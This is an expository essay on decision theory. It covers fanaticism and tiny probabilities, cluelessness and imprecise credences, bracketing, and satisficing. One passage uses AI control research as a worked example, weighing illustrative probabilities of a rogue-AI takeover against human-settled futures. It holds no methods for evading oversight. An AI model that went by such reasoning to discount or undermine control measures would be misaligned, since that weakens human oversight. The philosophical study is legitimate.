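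The simplest way to limit the weight of tiny probabilities is to ignore every outcome whose probability is below a fixed threshold. This fails because the probability of an outcome depends on how finely one describes it. Suppose a new vaccine has a 50% chance of working, and if it works, it will save between 100,001 and 110,000 people, with each number equally likely. Each of these 10,000 outcomes has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so an agent with Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 ignores them all. The only outcome left is failure, so the agent would rather save one person for certain than use the vaccine. If it had rounded the numbers to the nearest thousand, each outcome would have had a probability of about 1 in 20, and the agent would have chosen the vaccine. The rule also gives the agent nothing to evaluate when all the outcomes of an option fall below the threshold.

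A relative threshold, which excludes outcomes much less likely than the most likely one, still excludes every success, because failure is 10,000 times as likely as any particular success. Another amendment is to discard the least likely outcomes until their combined probability reaches 1 in 10,000. An agent following this rule no longer dismisses the vaccine, but its treatment of long shots depends on an irrelevant detail, how finely the other outcomes are divided. If a prize has a probability of 1 in 20,000 and everything else that might happen counts as one outcome, the agent discards the prize. If everything else is divided into 100,000 equally likely outcomes, each is less likely than the prize, so the agent discards ten of them and keeps the prize.

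Some versions ignore unlikely *states* instead, where a state is a way the world might be that determines what each option leads to. States are even easier to split. A shuffled pack of cards can be in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders, so any state that specifies the order of a pack has a probability below 10⁻⁶⁷. An agent that describes the world in that much detail will ignore every state, even when betting on a coin toss.

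*Tail discounting* avoids these problems by ranking an option's outcomes from worst to best. The agent cuts off a fixed amount of probability at each end, such as 1 in 10,000, and calculates the expected value of the rest. It uses the parts it cut off only to break ties. Splitting the vaccine's outcomes makes no difference, because they stay next to one another in the ranking. The agent cuts off only the two best and values the vaccine at about 52,500 lives. It also refuses Bostrom's mugger, whose reward lies entirely within the part it cuts off. Wilkinson's rule for the Aquila game doesn't give this protection, because the size of its cuts isn't fixed.

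Tail discounting respects stochastic dominance when ties are broken in this way, which makes it the most defensible of these versions. But it violates independence, which raises the question of whether agents who use it can be money-pumped.

It also does nothing about risks that accumulate. Suppose an agent with Buffon's threshold takes a shortcut every day that saves a minute and carries a 1 in 20,000 risk of death. Each day it ignores the risk, but over 50 years its chance of dying on the shortcut is about 60%. Lundgren and Stefánsson made this kind of objection to ignoring small risks in 2020. If the agent evaluated the habit as a whole, it would count the risk and stop. But then its decision would depend on whether it considers one walk or a lifetime of walks, which is another form of the splitting problem.

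### Probabilities that the evidence cannot resolve

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has proposed a version that rounds a probability down to zero, whatever its size, when the available evidence cannot distinguish it from zero. A lottery ticket with a 1 in 300 million chance of winning still counts, because anyone can work out the odds from the rules of the draw. Pascal's figure of 10⁻¹⁶ is rounded down to zero because he has no evidence that favours it over 10⁻²⁰ or zero.

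This gives a reason for the cut-off, which Condorcet's 1 in 144,768 lacks. It also suits deep uncertainty, where many of the numbers are guesses. However, it does not rule out fanaticism when the odds are known. If a reliable machine will save 10³⁰ people provided that a fair coin lands heads 66 times in a row, the evidence supports a probability of about 10⁻²⁰, and an agent that otherwise maximises expected value will let 100 people die to use the machine.

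Rounding tiny probabilities down to zero also requires a reason not to round them up instead. Evidence too weak to distinguish 10⁻¹⁶ from zero may also be too weak to distinguish it from 10⁻¹². Scepticism seems a reasonable default when someone promises a reward, but the same rule would treat the danger from a new technology that might cause a disaster as zero until someone had gathered enough evidence to measure it, which may be too late.

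### Small shifts between likely outcomes

In all the examples so far, the agent would get almost nothing without the long shot, but real choices are seldom like that. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, gives the example of voting. One more vote might raise a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to very slightly more, rather than from zero to a tiny chance. A donation to prevent human extinction likewise changes a risk that was already well above zero and well below one.

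Tail discounting gives no protection in such cases. Barrett changes the donor example by adding a 1% chance that 10²⁷ happy people will exist whatever the donor does. Funding the research raises this chance by 10⁻¹⁸. The agent no longer ignores the large population, because its probability is far above any plausible threshold. The extra 10⁻¹⁸ is therefore worth a billion lives in expectation, so the agent funds the research and lets the 1,000 people die.

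Barrett prefers *difference-making discounting*, in which the agent first subtracts what would have happened anyway and then applies tail discounting to the difference each option makes. The research has only a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of making any difference, so the donor chooses the charity, as most people would. The subtraction also prevents events the donor cannot affect, in ancient Egypt or elsewhere, from changing the ranking.

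The drawback is that a difference-making discounter sometimes violates stochastic dominance. In the Kepler-186f case, if the chance of success were small enough, it would choose Safe even though Risky dominates it, because Risky would probably make no difference. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the agent should care about. Tarsney thinks it should care about how well things turn out, not about its own contribution. Anyone who agrees with him needs another reason to refuse the research.

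### A circle of improvements

Tarsney's main result is that any rule for rejecting all such long shots must rank some options in a circle. He attacks a position he calls *General Anti-Fanaticism*. It holds that, for some large enough improvement and some small enough probability, an agent should always prefer a guaranteed improvement of that size to shifting that much probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The position applies no matter how far apart the two outcomes are or how likely the better one already was.

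As a small example with an unrealistically high threshold, suppose an agent would always rather save 100 more people, whatever happens, than move a probability of 25% or less from any outcome to a better one. It has five options, and the number of people saved depends on which of four equally likely cases is true.

| Option | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
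| 1 | 100 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 700 | 700 |
| 3 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 800 |
| 4 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

Options 0 and 1 both improve on a plan that saves nobody in case 1 and 500 people in each of the other cases. Option 1 saves 100 more people than the plan in every case. Option 0 saves 500 people in case 1 instead of nobody, which moves 25% of the probability from the worse outcome to the better one. The agent therefore prefers option 1 to option 0. By the same reasoning, it prefers option 2 to option 1, option 3 to option 2 and option 4 to option 3. But option 4 saves 100 fewer people than option 0 in every case, so the agent must also prefer option 0 to option 4.

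Lowering the threshold makes the circle of preferences longer but doesn't remove it. If the agent disregards shifts of one in a million, the same pattern with a million equally likely cases leads it in a million steps to an option that saves 100 fewer people whatever happens. The proof requires only that every outcome could be better, that an agent prefers a better outcome to a worse one when both are certain, and that its preferences do not form a circle. These assumptions are much weaker than the ones behind the arguments for fanaticism. The proof doesn't assume that anyone maximises expected value, or even that value comes in measurable amounts.

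Agents with bounded utility and agents that discount tails both avoid cyclic preferences, so both must sometimes prefer a tiny shift in probability to a sure improvement, though they do so in different cases.

For bounded utility, let *x* be the number of lives and *k* be one million. Suppose humanity faces a risk *r* of soon becoming extinct, which has a utility of 0, and will otherwise have a vast and happy future, with a utility very close to 1. Saving 100 people whatever happens adds about 0.0001 to utility if extinction follows and almost nothing otherwise, so it raises expected utility by about 0.0001*r*. Reducing the risk by *p* raises it by about *p*, so the agent prefers the reduction whenever *p* is more than 0.0001*r*. If *r* is 50%, *p* must be more than 1 in 20,000, and preferring the reduction is hardly fanatical. But if *r* is only 10⁻¹⁷, the agent will let 100 people die to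 reduce it by 10⁻²⁰.

A tail discounter ignores a risk of 10⁻¹⁷ altogether, but still chooses badly when the risk is substantial. If humanity has a 50% chance of a future with 10¹⁷ lives, neither outcome is in the tails. Raising that chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ is then worth 200 lives in expectation, just as it is for an expected value maximiser, and the agent prefers it to saving 100 people. A mugger who understood tail discounting would therefore offer to raise very slightly the probability of a good future that was already fairly likely, rather than promise a reward that was otherwise extremely improbable.

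One could instead accept the circle. Tarsney describes a rule called *quantile discounting*, which compares two options percentile by percentile, from their worst outcomes to their best. If one option is better at nearly every percentile, the agent prefers it, however much worse it is at the rest. This rule fully matches the intuition against long shots, and it ranks the five options above in a circle if its threshold is high enough. Tarsney considers this a serious drawback but notes that an agent that ignores shifts smaller than 10⁻¹⁵ need not have any circle shorter than 10¹⁵ steps, and is unlikely to face such a long series of choices.

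An agent that returns to expected value as soon as a shift in probability exceeds its threshold can have cyclic preferences. Barrett gives the example of a difference-making discounter that ignores probabilities of 5% or less. It gives up a certain $1,000,000 for a 95% chance of $1,000,000 plus a guaranteed $50, then gives that up for a 90% chance plus a guaranteed $100. But its chance of the million is 10 percentage points higher with the first option than with the third. That difference exceeds its threshold, so it prefers the first option to the third. With a large enough prize, three options are enough to produce such a cycle at any threshold.

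Another way to avoid fanaticism is to let utility reach a maximum, beyond which further improvements add nothing. If a trillion long and happy lives have the maximum utility, an agent need not care about raising the chance of anything better. Tarsney rejects this because it makes the agent indifferent between getting a trillion such lives for certain and getting a trillion and one for certain. It would be odd to stop caring about the additional person only because this makes decisions under risk easier.

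Tarsney's result counts against requiring agents to reject every long shot, but it does not show that fanaticism is true. An agent with bounded utility satisfies all his assumptions and still turns down Bostrom's mugger. Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should adopt a weaker requirement. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism.

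One such attitude is to leave some options unranked. For example, an agent might start with only one preference among the five options above, which is that it prefers option 0 to option 4. It may trade option 0 for option 1, option 1 for option 2, and option 2 for option 3, provided that after each trade it ranks the new option at least as high as the old one. It must then rank option 3 at least as high as option 0, and therefore above option 4, so it refuses to trade option 3 for option 4.

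## The case for suspending judgement

Tarsney's agent leaves some options unranked because of its attitude to extreme risks. Other philosophers argue that an agent should do so when its evidence is too coarse to fix the probabilities. They think it should suspend judgement rather than conclude that one option is better or that the two are equally good, in ordinary choices as well as exotic ones.

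### From a drowning boy to malaria nets

The philosopher James Lenman set out the problem of *cluelessness* in 2000. An agent is clueless if it has no justified view about which of two actions has the better overall consequences. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) illustrates the problem with a German priest's story about Johann Kühberger, who said that he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when they were both boys.

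Neither Kühberger nor his parents, who made the rescue possible by conceiving him when they did, could have foreseen what would follow. Such unforeseeable effects may continue for as long as there are people, and they probably account for most of the difference in value between any two actions. Someone who judges actions only by their consequences therefore seems to have almost no basis for choosing between them.

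One reply is that an agent can calculate an expected value without knowing what will happen. A rescued child might become a tyrant but might equally well stop one, so the possibilities cancel out. Hilary Greaves accepted this reply for such cases in 2016, but argued that it fails in cases of what she called *complex* cluelessness. In those cases, the agent has some reason to think the unforeseen effects favour one action, some reason to think they favour the other, and no clear way to weigh these reasons.

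Mogensen considers a donor choosing between two charities. GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. Malaria nets look far better on these figures, but saving children may also increase the population. Parents may respond by having fewer children, and studies disagree about whether this fully offsets the lives saved. A larger population might produce more inventions or do more environmental damage, and either could slightly change the risk of human extinction. Mogensen argues that even a change of one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point in that risk could dominate the calculation. He concludes that a donor who cares only about the total good need not prefer either charity to the other.

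Part of this argument depends on giving tiny probabilities their full weight. A donor who used Barrett's difference-making discounting would ignore such a small change in the risk of extinction. But the effects on population are not improbable, so the donor would still have to weigh them.

Mogensen admits that he cannot prove that a rational donor's probabilities must be spread widely enough to leave the charities unranked. The philosopher James Joyce found a counterexample to the simple rule that credences should cover every chance the evidence leaves open. In it, someone draws a coin from an urn where every biased coin is matched by another with the opposite bias. The coin's chance of landing heads could be almost anything, yet the right credence in heads is exactly 1/2. People who expect unknown effects to cancel out treat the future like this urn. But the urn is symmetrical because someone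 filled it that way, and nobody has shown that the future has a similar symmetry. Mogensen therefore has some basis for putting the burden of proof on his opponents, though his own case rests largely on intuition.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

Mogensen's donor can at least name the effects that cause the trouble. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, starts from the fact that agents have never thought of many of the outcomes that matter, and understand others only in outline. DiGiovanni restated the argument in 2026, and Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, quotes its three premises. In simpler terms, they are:

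- To justify preferring one action to another on impartial grounds, an agent must in some sense expect that an idealised version of itself, able to add up all the consequences, would give that action the higher expected value.
- If the agent's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, it has no basis for expecting that value to be higher, lower or the same.
- Our understanding of any two actions is that coarse.

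It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds, which count everyone's welfare equally, wherever and whenever they live.

DiGiovanni compares strategies by their *unawareness-inclusive expected value*. The agent lists the broad hypotheses it can think of and adds a catch-all for everything else. It divides each hypothesis into more specific scenarios, gives each scenario a value, and considers every defensible way of assigning probabilities to the scenarios. Each assignment yields an ordinary expected value, and the measure is the whole set of these values. One strategy is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every assignment.

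DiGiovanni applies the measure to AI control, research on preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they try to. The table shows two estimates of the effect of this research, which differ only in the value assigned to a future in which relatively benevolent humans permanently settle which values guide civilisation.

| Who settles the future | Change in probability | Value (first estimate) | Contribution | Value (second estimate) | Contribution |
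|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 | 0.2 | +0.0020 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | | +0.0058 | | −0.0122 |

Under both estimates, the research makes a future controlled by rogue AI two percentage points less likely. This does good on the first estimate and harm on the second, so the agent cannot say whether the research is better than doing nothing. The research could also do harm for other reasons, such as by making AI companies complacent, or by preventing a takeover only for a catastrophic war to follow.

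DiGiovanni says that the numbers are made up and that this illustrates the problem, because nobody has grounds for choosing narrower ranges. But one could reasonably exclude the second estimate, which makes a future run by benevolent humans less than a third as good as one run by rogue AI. Greaves and William MacAskill made a similar objection in 2021, denying that any reasonable set of probability functions would include one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100.

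DiGiovanni responds that the hypotheses people know about are a biased sample. People notice possibilities that interest them, that their colleagues discuss or that make their plans look good. Discovering a new danger should therefore change an agent's view of the dangers it has not yet discovered, but it is unclear by how much, or even in which direction. In the many-muggers reply, Pascal has no reason to favour either side, whereas DiGiovanni's agent has reasons on both sides and cannot weigh them, so it has no basis for treating them as equal.

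Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, agrees that the unknown effects are unlikely to cancel out, but treats the problem as one of fragile credences, which a little more evidence or thought could change a great deal. On this view, an agent can still have a best guess and act on it. DiGiovanni objects that picking one number from a wide range, or averaging the range, misrepresents what the agent knows. This is a fair objection about the agent's beliefs, but it does not show that acting on a best guess is wrong, since an agent that chooses between unranked options also chooses arbitrarily.

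### Two rules for choosing without a ranking

An agent with imprecise credences has a set of probability functions and needs a rule for choosing between options based on that set. *Maximality* permits any option that no single rival beats on every function. *E-admissibility*, which Mogensen calls the liberal rule, permits any option that is best on at least one function.

An example from Thornley separates the two rules. Suppose an agent knows so little about some claim X that its probabilities for X range from 0.5% to 99.5%. It has three options, and the table gives the expected number of lives saved:

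| Option | X is 0.5% likely | X is 50% likely | X is 99.5% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 100 people if X is true | 0.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| Save 100 people if X is false | 99.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Save 1 person for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Maximality permits the bet on X, the bet against X and the sure option. It permits the sure option because the bet on X doesn't beat it when X is very unlikely, and the bet against X doesn't beat it when X is very likely. E-admissibility permits only the two bets, because the sure option isn't best at any probability of X.

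E-admissibility seems to give the better answer here, but Mogensen has two objections to it. One is that its comparison of two options can depend on a third. Without the bet against X, E-admissibility would permit saving one person for certain, since that is better than the bet on X when X is very unlikely. Adding the bet against X makes the sure option impermissible, even though neither bet beats it on every function.

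The other objection concerns an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability function strictly favours both choices, so Mogensen counts this pattern as a violation of E-admissibility, whereas maximality allows it. Mogensen claims only that no rival to maximality is clearly better, not that maximality is certainly correct.

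Neither rule prevents fanaticism. When the committee is split between saving 100 lives and gambling on saving 10²⁰, suspending judgement removes the obligation to gamble, but both rules still permit it. If new evidence raised the lowest estimate of the gamble's probability of success above 10⁻¹⁸, the committee would no longer be divided, and both rules would require the gamble.

### Elga's two bets

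In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga presented a case meant to show that imprecise credences lead to bad decisions. An agent's credence in some claim H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. It knows that someone will offer it two bets, one straight after the other:

| Bet | If H is true | If H is false | Expected value at 0.1 | Expected value at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
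| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

An agent who takes both bets is certain to gain $5. But each bet has positive expected value on some of the agent's probabilities and negative expected value on others, so maximality and E-admissibility both permit the agent to refuse A and then refuse B. An agent with a single probability for H would never refuse both, because A is worth taking whenever that probability is below 0.6 and B whenever it is above 0.4.

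Defenders of imprecise credences can reply that a series of choices may be irrational even if each choice is rational. An agent that compares whole plans will rule out refusing both bets, because accepting both does better on every probability function. But if the agent refuses A anyway, it may still refuse B when B is considered on its own. To prevent this, the agent must count its earlier refusal as a reason against refusing B. This is a reasonable demand on an agent that remembers its choices, but it is an additional requirement that the original rule doesn't contain.

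Another reply is to judge each option by its lowest expected value, as Gilboa and Schmeidler's cautious agent does. If such an agent works backwards from the second bet, it sees that accepting A will lead it to accept B and gain $5, while refusing A will lead it to refuse B and gain nothing. It therefore accepts both. Mogensen thinks this rule is too pessimistic, and notes that it can make an agent pay to avoid free information.

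Elga's case shows a weakness in applying either permissive rule to one choice at a time. But the weakness is limited, because the agent misses a sure gain but loses no money, and both rules also permit it to accept the two bets. Whether incomplete preferences can lead to an actual loss is a separate question.

### Does suspending judgement mean doing nothing?

Under maximality, an agent may choose among options it cannot rank, so suspending judgement does not by itself cause paralysis. DiGiovanni gives no special status to inaction, since doing nothing also has unknown consequences.

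The agent may still have no impartial reason to do anything in particular, including to think harder. Suppose research would lead it to an action with an expected value of 1 on every one of its probability functions. Without the research, it would take an action whose expected value ranges from −50 to 50 across those functions. The action it would take after the research is clearly better than doing nothing, but the agent cannot say that it is better than what it would have done anyway.

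DiGiovanni restricts the conclusion to impartial altruism. Someone who is clueless about the total consequences of a lie can still refuse to tell it because they value honesty, and can help an injured stranger out of compassion. If other moral reasons like these remain when the argument is right, a person who breaks a promise for the sake of the far future may do wrong without justification. This answers the suggestion that we may as well act as though the argument were wrong, because nothing would be at stake if it were right.

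However, most moral views give some weight to consequences. A judge quoted in *Announcing*, the launch post for a 2026 competition on cluelessness, points out that any plausible view should favour saving two drowning children over one, other things being equal. If the reason is that saving two has better total consequences, the problem of cluelessness returns. In *Bracketing cluelessness*, Clifton (2025) describes a related problem for an agent that divides its confidence between moral theories and averages their scores for each action. If one theory's score is indeterminate, the average can be indeterminate too, and then the agent cannot condemn even an obviously evil act.

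### Bracketing

*Bracketing* is an attempt to keep the parts of consequentialism that still give an answer. It sets aside the consequences an agent is clueless about and bases the decision on the rest. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, apply it to a simplified version of Mogensen's donation. The future is worth −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't:

| Donation | Value for the child at risk of malaria | Value for the sick child | Chance that resources run out | Total expected value |
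|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 10 | 0 | 30% to 80% | −60 to 15 |
| A wish | 0 | 1 | 30% | 6 |

The donor cannot rank the donations by their totals, because 6 lies inside the range from −60 to 15. But the donor is clueless only about the effects on future people. Without those effects, the nets provide 10 units and the wish provides 1, so the donor should buy the nets.

Kollin and colleagues distinguish two versions of bracketing. *Bottom-up* bracketing considers each person separately and drops everyone for whom the comparison is unclear. *Top-down* bracketing looks for the largest groups whose combined welfare the agent can compare, and ranks one option higher if it is at least as good for all of these groups and better for some.

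The two versions can disagree. Suppose that one option gives 1 unit to Ann and 10 to either Bob or Cal, depending on an event of unknown probability. A second option gives nothing to Ann and 20 units to whichever of Bob and Cal would get nothing under the first. Bottom-up bracketing excludes Bob and Cal, because it is unclear which option is better for either of them, and favours the first option because it is better for Ann. The second option produces 20 units in total whatever happens, and the first only 11. Top-down bracketing favours the second option because the agent can compare the totals for all three people. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing for this reason.

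Both versions can rank options in a circle because they may set aside different people in different comparisons. In one of Clifton's examples, A is one unit better than B for one person, and B is one unit better than C for that same person. In both comparisons, it is unclear which option is better for a second person. But C is at least six units better than A for the two people together. Bracketing therefore ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. Kollin and colleagues use a different choice rule for such cases, and they argue that their version for series of choices avoids sure losses.

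The more serious difficulty is deciding what to bracket. Clifton leaves open whether to bracket people or regions of space and time, which are much like the places used to compare infinite worlds. Actions affect who will be born, which makes it hard to compare future people's prospects one by one. Regions are easier to compare and more likely to yield a verdict, but they have no moral importance in themselves.

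Bracketing can also fail to give a verdict. For example, eating less meat might spare farmed animals but increase the number of wild animals with miserable lives. If the agent can judge the effect on each group but not the combined effect, considering only farmed animals favours the change, while considering only wild animals counts against it. Bracketing also doesn't allow an agent to ignore every indirect effect. A donor may know enough about how saving lives affects meat consumption that they have to take the effects on farmed animals into account.

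### The 2026 competition

The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), held from 17 to 23 August, invited objections to DiGiovanni's argument. It drew 76 essays, according to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026). The judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, gave Thornley first prize but did not award the largest prize, which offered up to $50,000 for an essay that meaningfully changed how they thought about cluelessness. All three had helped to develop the view being criticised, so their verdict is useful mainly for its detailed objections.

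Thornley's main argument adds a fair coin to the example about X. The agent bets on X if the coin lands heads and against X if it lands tails. This saves 50 lives in expectation whatever the probability of X, so it is better than saving one person on every probability function. Maximality then forbids the sure option as well. More generally, under some technical conditions, any option that is best on no probability function is worse on every function than some random mixture of the other options. If Thornley is right, impartial reasons sometimes favour one action over another, even for an agent that is clueless about X.

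Clifton objects that the preference for the coin toss does not last. The agent must prefer the toss to saving one person, but however the coin lands, the agent then holds a bet that it does not prefer to saving one person. Clifton would like a rule that avoids this but doesn't have one. Until someone finds one, Thornley's example is a good reason to doubt that impartial altruism *never* favours one action over another.

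Its practical reach is smaller than Thornley first thought. Thornley argued that giving exactly $5 to Make-A-Wish isn't best on any reasonable probability function, because no amount of reflection would show that $5 is better than both $4.99 and $5.01. A commenter replied that the three amounts might be equally good, and Thornley conceded that the test fails. An agent would instead have to ask whether $5 could be best or tied for best among all its options, which is much harder to answer.

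Thornley advises choosing an option that is uniquely best on some probability function in the set. This comes close to picking one function and maximising expected value on it. Clifton considers being best on one function weak support for an option, since the same option may be terrible on another.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, objects to how suddenly maximality's verdicts can change. Suppose an action's expected value ranges from −1 to a million lives. Under maximality, the action does not rank above doing nothing, but it becomes strictly better if a little more evidence raises the lower end to 1. Vinding argues that justification should come in degrees. One formula he suggests divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. By this formula, an action whose expected value ranges from −1 to 99 lives is better than doing nothing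 to degree 49/50, or 0.98.

This seems a sensible way to treat a single dissenting function, but the result depends on the ends of the ranges. Applied to Kollin and colleagues' figures, the formula favours granting a wish over buying nets to degree 0.76, because the range for the nets has a midpoint of −22.5. If the highest chance that resources run out were 40% instead of 80%, the range would be 0 to 15 and the formula would favour the nets. Clifton mainly worries that nobody can locate the ends of such ranges even roughly. Mogensen adds that whether one action is preferable to another seems to be a yes-or-no question, and wishes Vinding had explained how a matter of degree answers it.

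Clifton also objects that the formula violates independence. Suppose option A is worth 3, 0 and 0 on three probability functions, and option B is worth 1 on all of them. The midpoints are 1.5 and 1, so A is better. Now add a distant event that neither option affects, worth 0, 10 and −10 on the same functions. A is then worth 3, 10 and −10, with a midpoint of 0, and B is worth 1, 11 and −9, with a midpoint of 1. The distant event has made B better than A, just as events in ancient Egypt could reverse the ranking for an agent with bounded utility.

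The other second-prize essay, *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), defends bottom-up bracketing by arguing that reasons to help come from individual people. If Ann has a clear complaint against an option and nobody has a clear complaint against the alternative, a larger total should not override her complaint. Mogensen replies that this depends on how we identify people. If we use the name "Twiggy" for whichever of Bob and Cal would receive 20 units from the second option, then the first option is certain to be worse for Twiggy, who has a much stronger complaint than Ann. DiGiovanni finds the defence persuasive but doubts that bottom-up bracketing will guide real decisions, because a donation to buy malaria nets seems likely to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

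## The case for settling on what is good enough

A donor who cannot rank buying malaria nets against granting a sick child's wish is stuck only if they insist on finding the better option. Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, argued in the 1950s that people facing complicated choices seldom look for the best option and could not identify it if they did.

### Aspiration levels

Economists in the mid-1950s assumed that a rational agent knows each option's possible outcomes, can rank them all and can calculate which option is best. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), found no evidence that people do this when a choice is at all complex. In his model, the agent sets an *aspiration level*, a standard that divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. It examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets the standard. Simon named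 this *satisficing* in 1956.

Someone selling a house might decide to accept any offer of at least $15,000. They would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but if buyers arrive one by one and want an immediate answer, the seller can't compare the two offers. Satisficing also saves work. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game could be played in about 10²⁴ ways. By looking for a clearly winning sequence instead of the best one, he could choose a move after examining fewer than 100 sequences.

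An agent can satisfice without a single scale of value. Someone looking for a job can insist on a minimum salary and a tolerable climate without deciding how many dollars a sunny day is worth. If no job meets both standards, they can keep looking or lower their standards. Simon thought that an agent's standards tend to fall when satisfactory options are hard to find and rise when they are easy to find.

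In a 1956 paper, Herbert Simon considered an animal that has to find food before it starves. Suppose one place in 1,000 has food and each move brings 100 new places into view. An animal that wanders at random and heads for the first food it sees has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of going 100 moves without seeing any. It does well without a utility function because its needs are simple and food is easy to find.

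The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer studies other *heuristics*, simple rules that ignore some of the available information. One of them, *take-the-best*, compares two options on the most reliable clue that distinguishes them and disregards the rest. To guess which of two cities is larger, someone might ask whether either is a national capital and, if only one is, choose that one. As Mogensen and Thorstad note, such rules can be both quicker and more accurate than complicated ones. A complicated rule fitted to a few past cases also fits chance features of those cases, which will not recur.

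Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths keep the idea of optimality but apply it to thinking. In their *resource-rational analysis*, they try to identify the way of thinking that would serve a brain best, given the brain's limits and the resources that way of thinking uses. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, describes a similar standard for machines, which he calls *bounded optimality*. A finite machine can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them does as well as any other in the environments the machine is meant for. Finding that program may be much harder than the problems it is supposed to solve.

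### When stopping early is optimal

Satisficing is sometimes exactly what an optimiser would do. Suppose a seller receives offers that are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each offer costs 0.02 to obtain. A seller who already holds an offer of *s* gains from another only if it is higher, which has a probability of 1 − *s*. The average gain is then half of 1 − *s*. One more offer is worth its cost until

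(1 − s)²/2 = 0.02, so 1 − s = 0.2 and s = 0.8

The best rule is therefore to accept the first offer above 0.8. The table compares it with other standards.

| Standard | Average number of offers | Average accepted offer | Cost of search | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
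| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 2.00 | −1.005 |

A standard that is slightly wrong costs the seller little, but insisting on near perfection is ruinous.

In an appendix, Simon derives the general rule that a seller's acceptance price should equal what they can expect to get by continuing to search. To calculate this price, the seller needs the probabilities of all future offers. A seller who doesn't have them can start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in. They may accept the same offer as a seller who did the calculation, but they accept it because it seems good enough, without comparing the cost of getting another offer with the expected gain.

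The two methods lead to different behaviour when very large offers are likely enough. Suppose each offer is a prize from the St. Petersburg game, and the agent may keep only one. Whatever the agent already holds, the expected gain from another draw is infinite, so an optimiser with unbounded utility never stops, no matter how much it loses by drawing again. A satisficer who wants at least 1,000 lives stops after 512 draws on average.

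### Deciding how long to think

The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967 that expected utility theory absurdly requires someone betting on a remote digit of π to calculate that digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. The obvious remedy is to treat thinking as another action that takes time and effort, but then the agent has to decide how much thinking to do, which also takes thought.

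Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, describes a choice between $100 and a payment that is $200 if a particular 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent knows this rule but doesn't know whether the number is prime. It could try to calculate the answer, or first buy a book of algorithms to find a faster method. The agent is also uncertain how well each of these options would work, so it has further options for reducing that uncertainty.

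Lipman proves that this expansion ends in a set of options that already includes every way the agent could reduce its uncertainty about the options in the set. Constructing this set may take more than an ordinary infinite series of steps, but the theorist carries out those steps, while the agent chooses what looks best to it. Economists can therefore consistently describe a limited agent as using the decision procedure it considers best, but the proof doesn't give the agent a way to find a good procedure.

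Thorstad (2022) argues in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* that an agent who satisfices, settling for a decision procedure that is good enough, still has to choose a standard, an order of search and a way of adjusting the standard, and can deliberate about each of them. His own solution is to assess actions and deliberation separately. Suppose someone wants a hotel room for under $150, within five miles of a conference. They reject an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and book a barely acceptable one. Thorstad would say that the search was a rational way to decide, but that the booking was irrational. He adds that, on many views, people face only the first few levels of decisions about how to decide because they lack the capacity for higher ones, though he does not rule out the view that they face infinitely many.

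This explains how a choice can have a right answer despite the regress. In practice, people avoid the regress by starting from habits, which they question only when something prompts them to.

Researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to calculate when an agent should stop deliberating. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the *value of computation* as the expected improvement in a decision from performing a computation and the best ones to follow it, minus a penalty for performing them. The agent should act once no computation has a positive value. Calculating this value exactly requires considering every sequence of computations the agent might perform, which can be harder than solving the original problem. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald therefore used a *single-step assumption*, which values each computation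 as though it were the last.

This example adapts one in *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012). A program is choosing between two moves in a game. The first wins half the time. The second wins either one-third or two-thirds of the time, and the two rates are equally likely. The program can simulate games with the second move, but each simulation deducts 0.005 of a win from its score.

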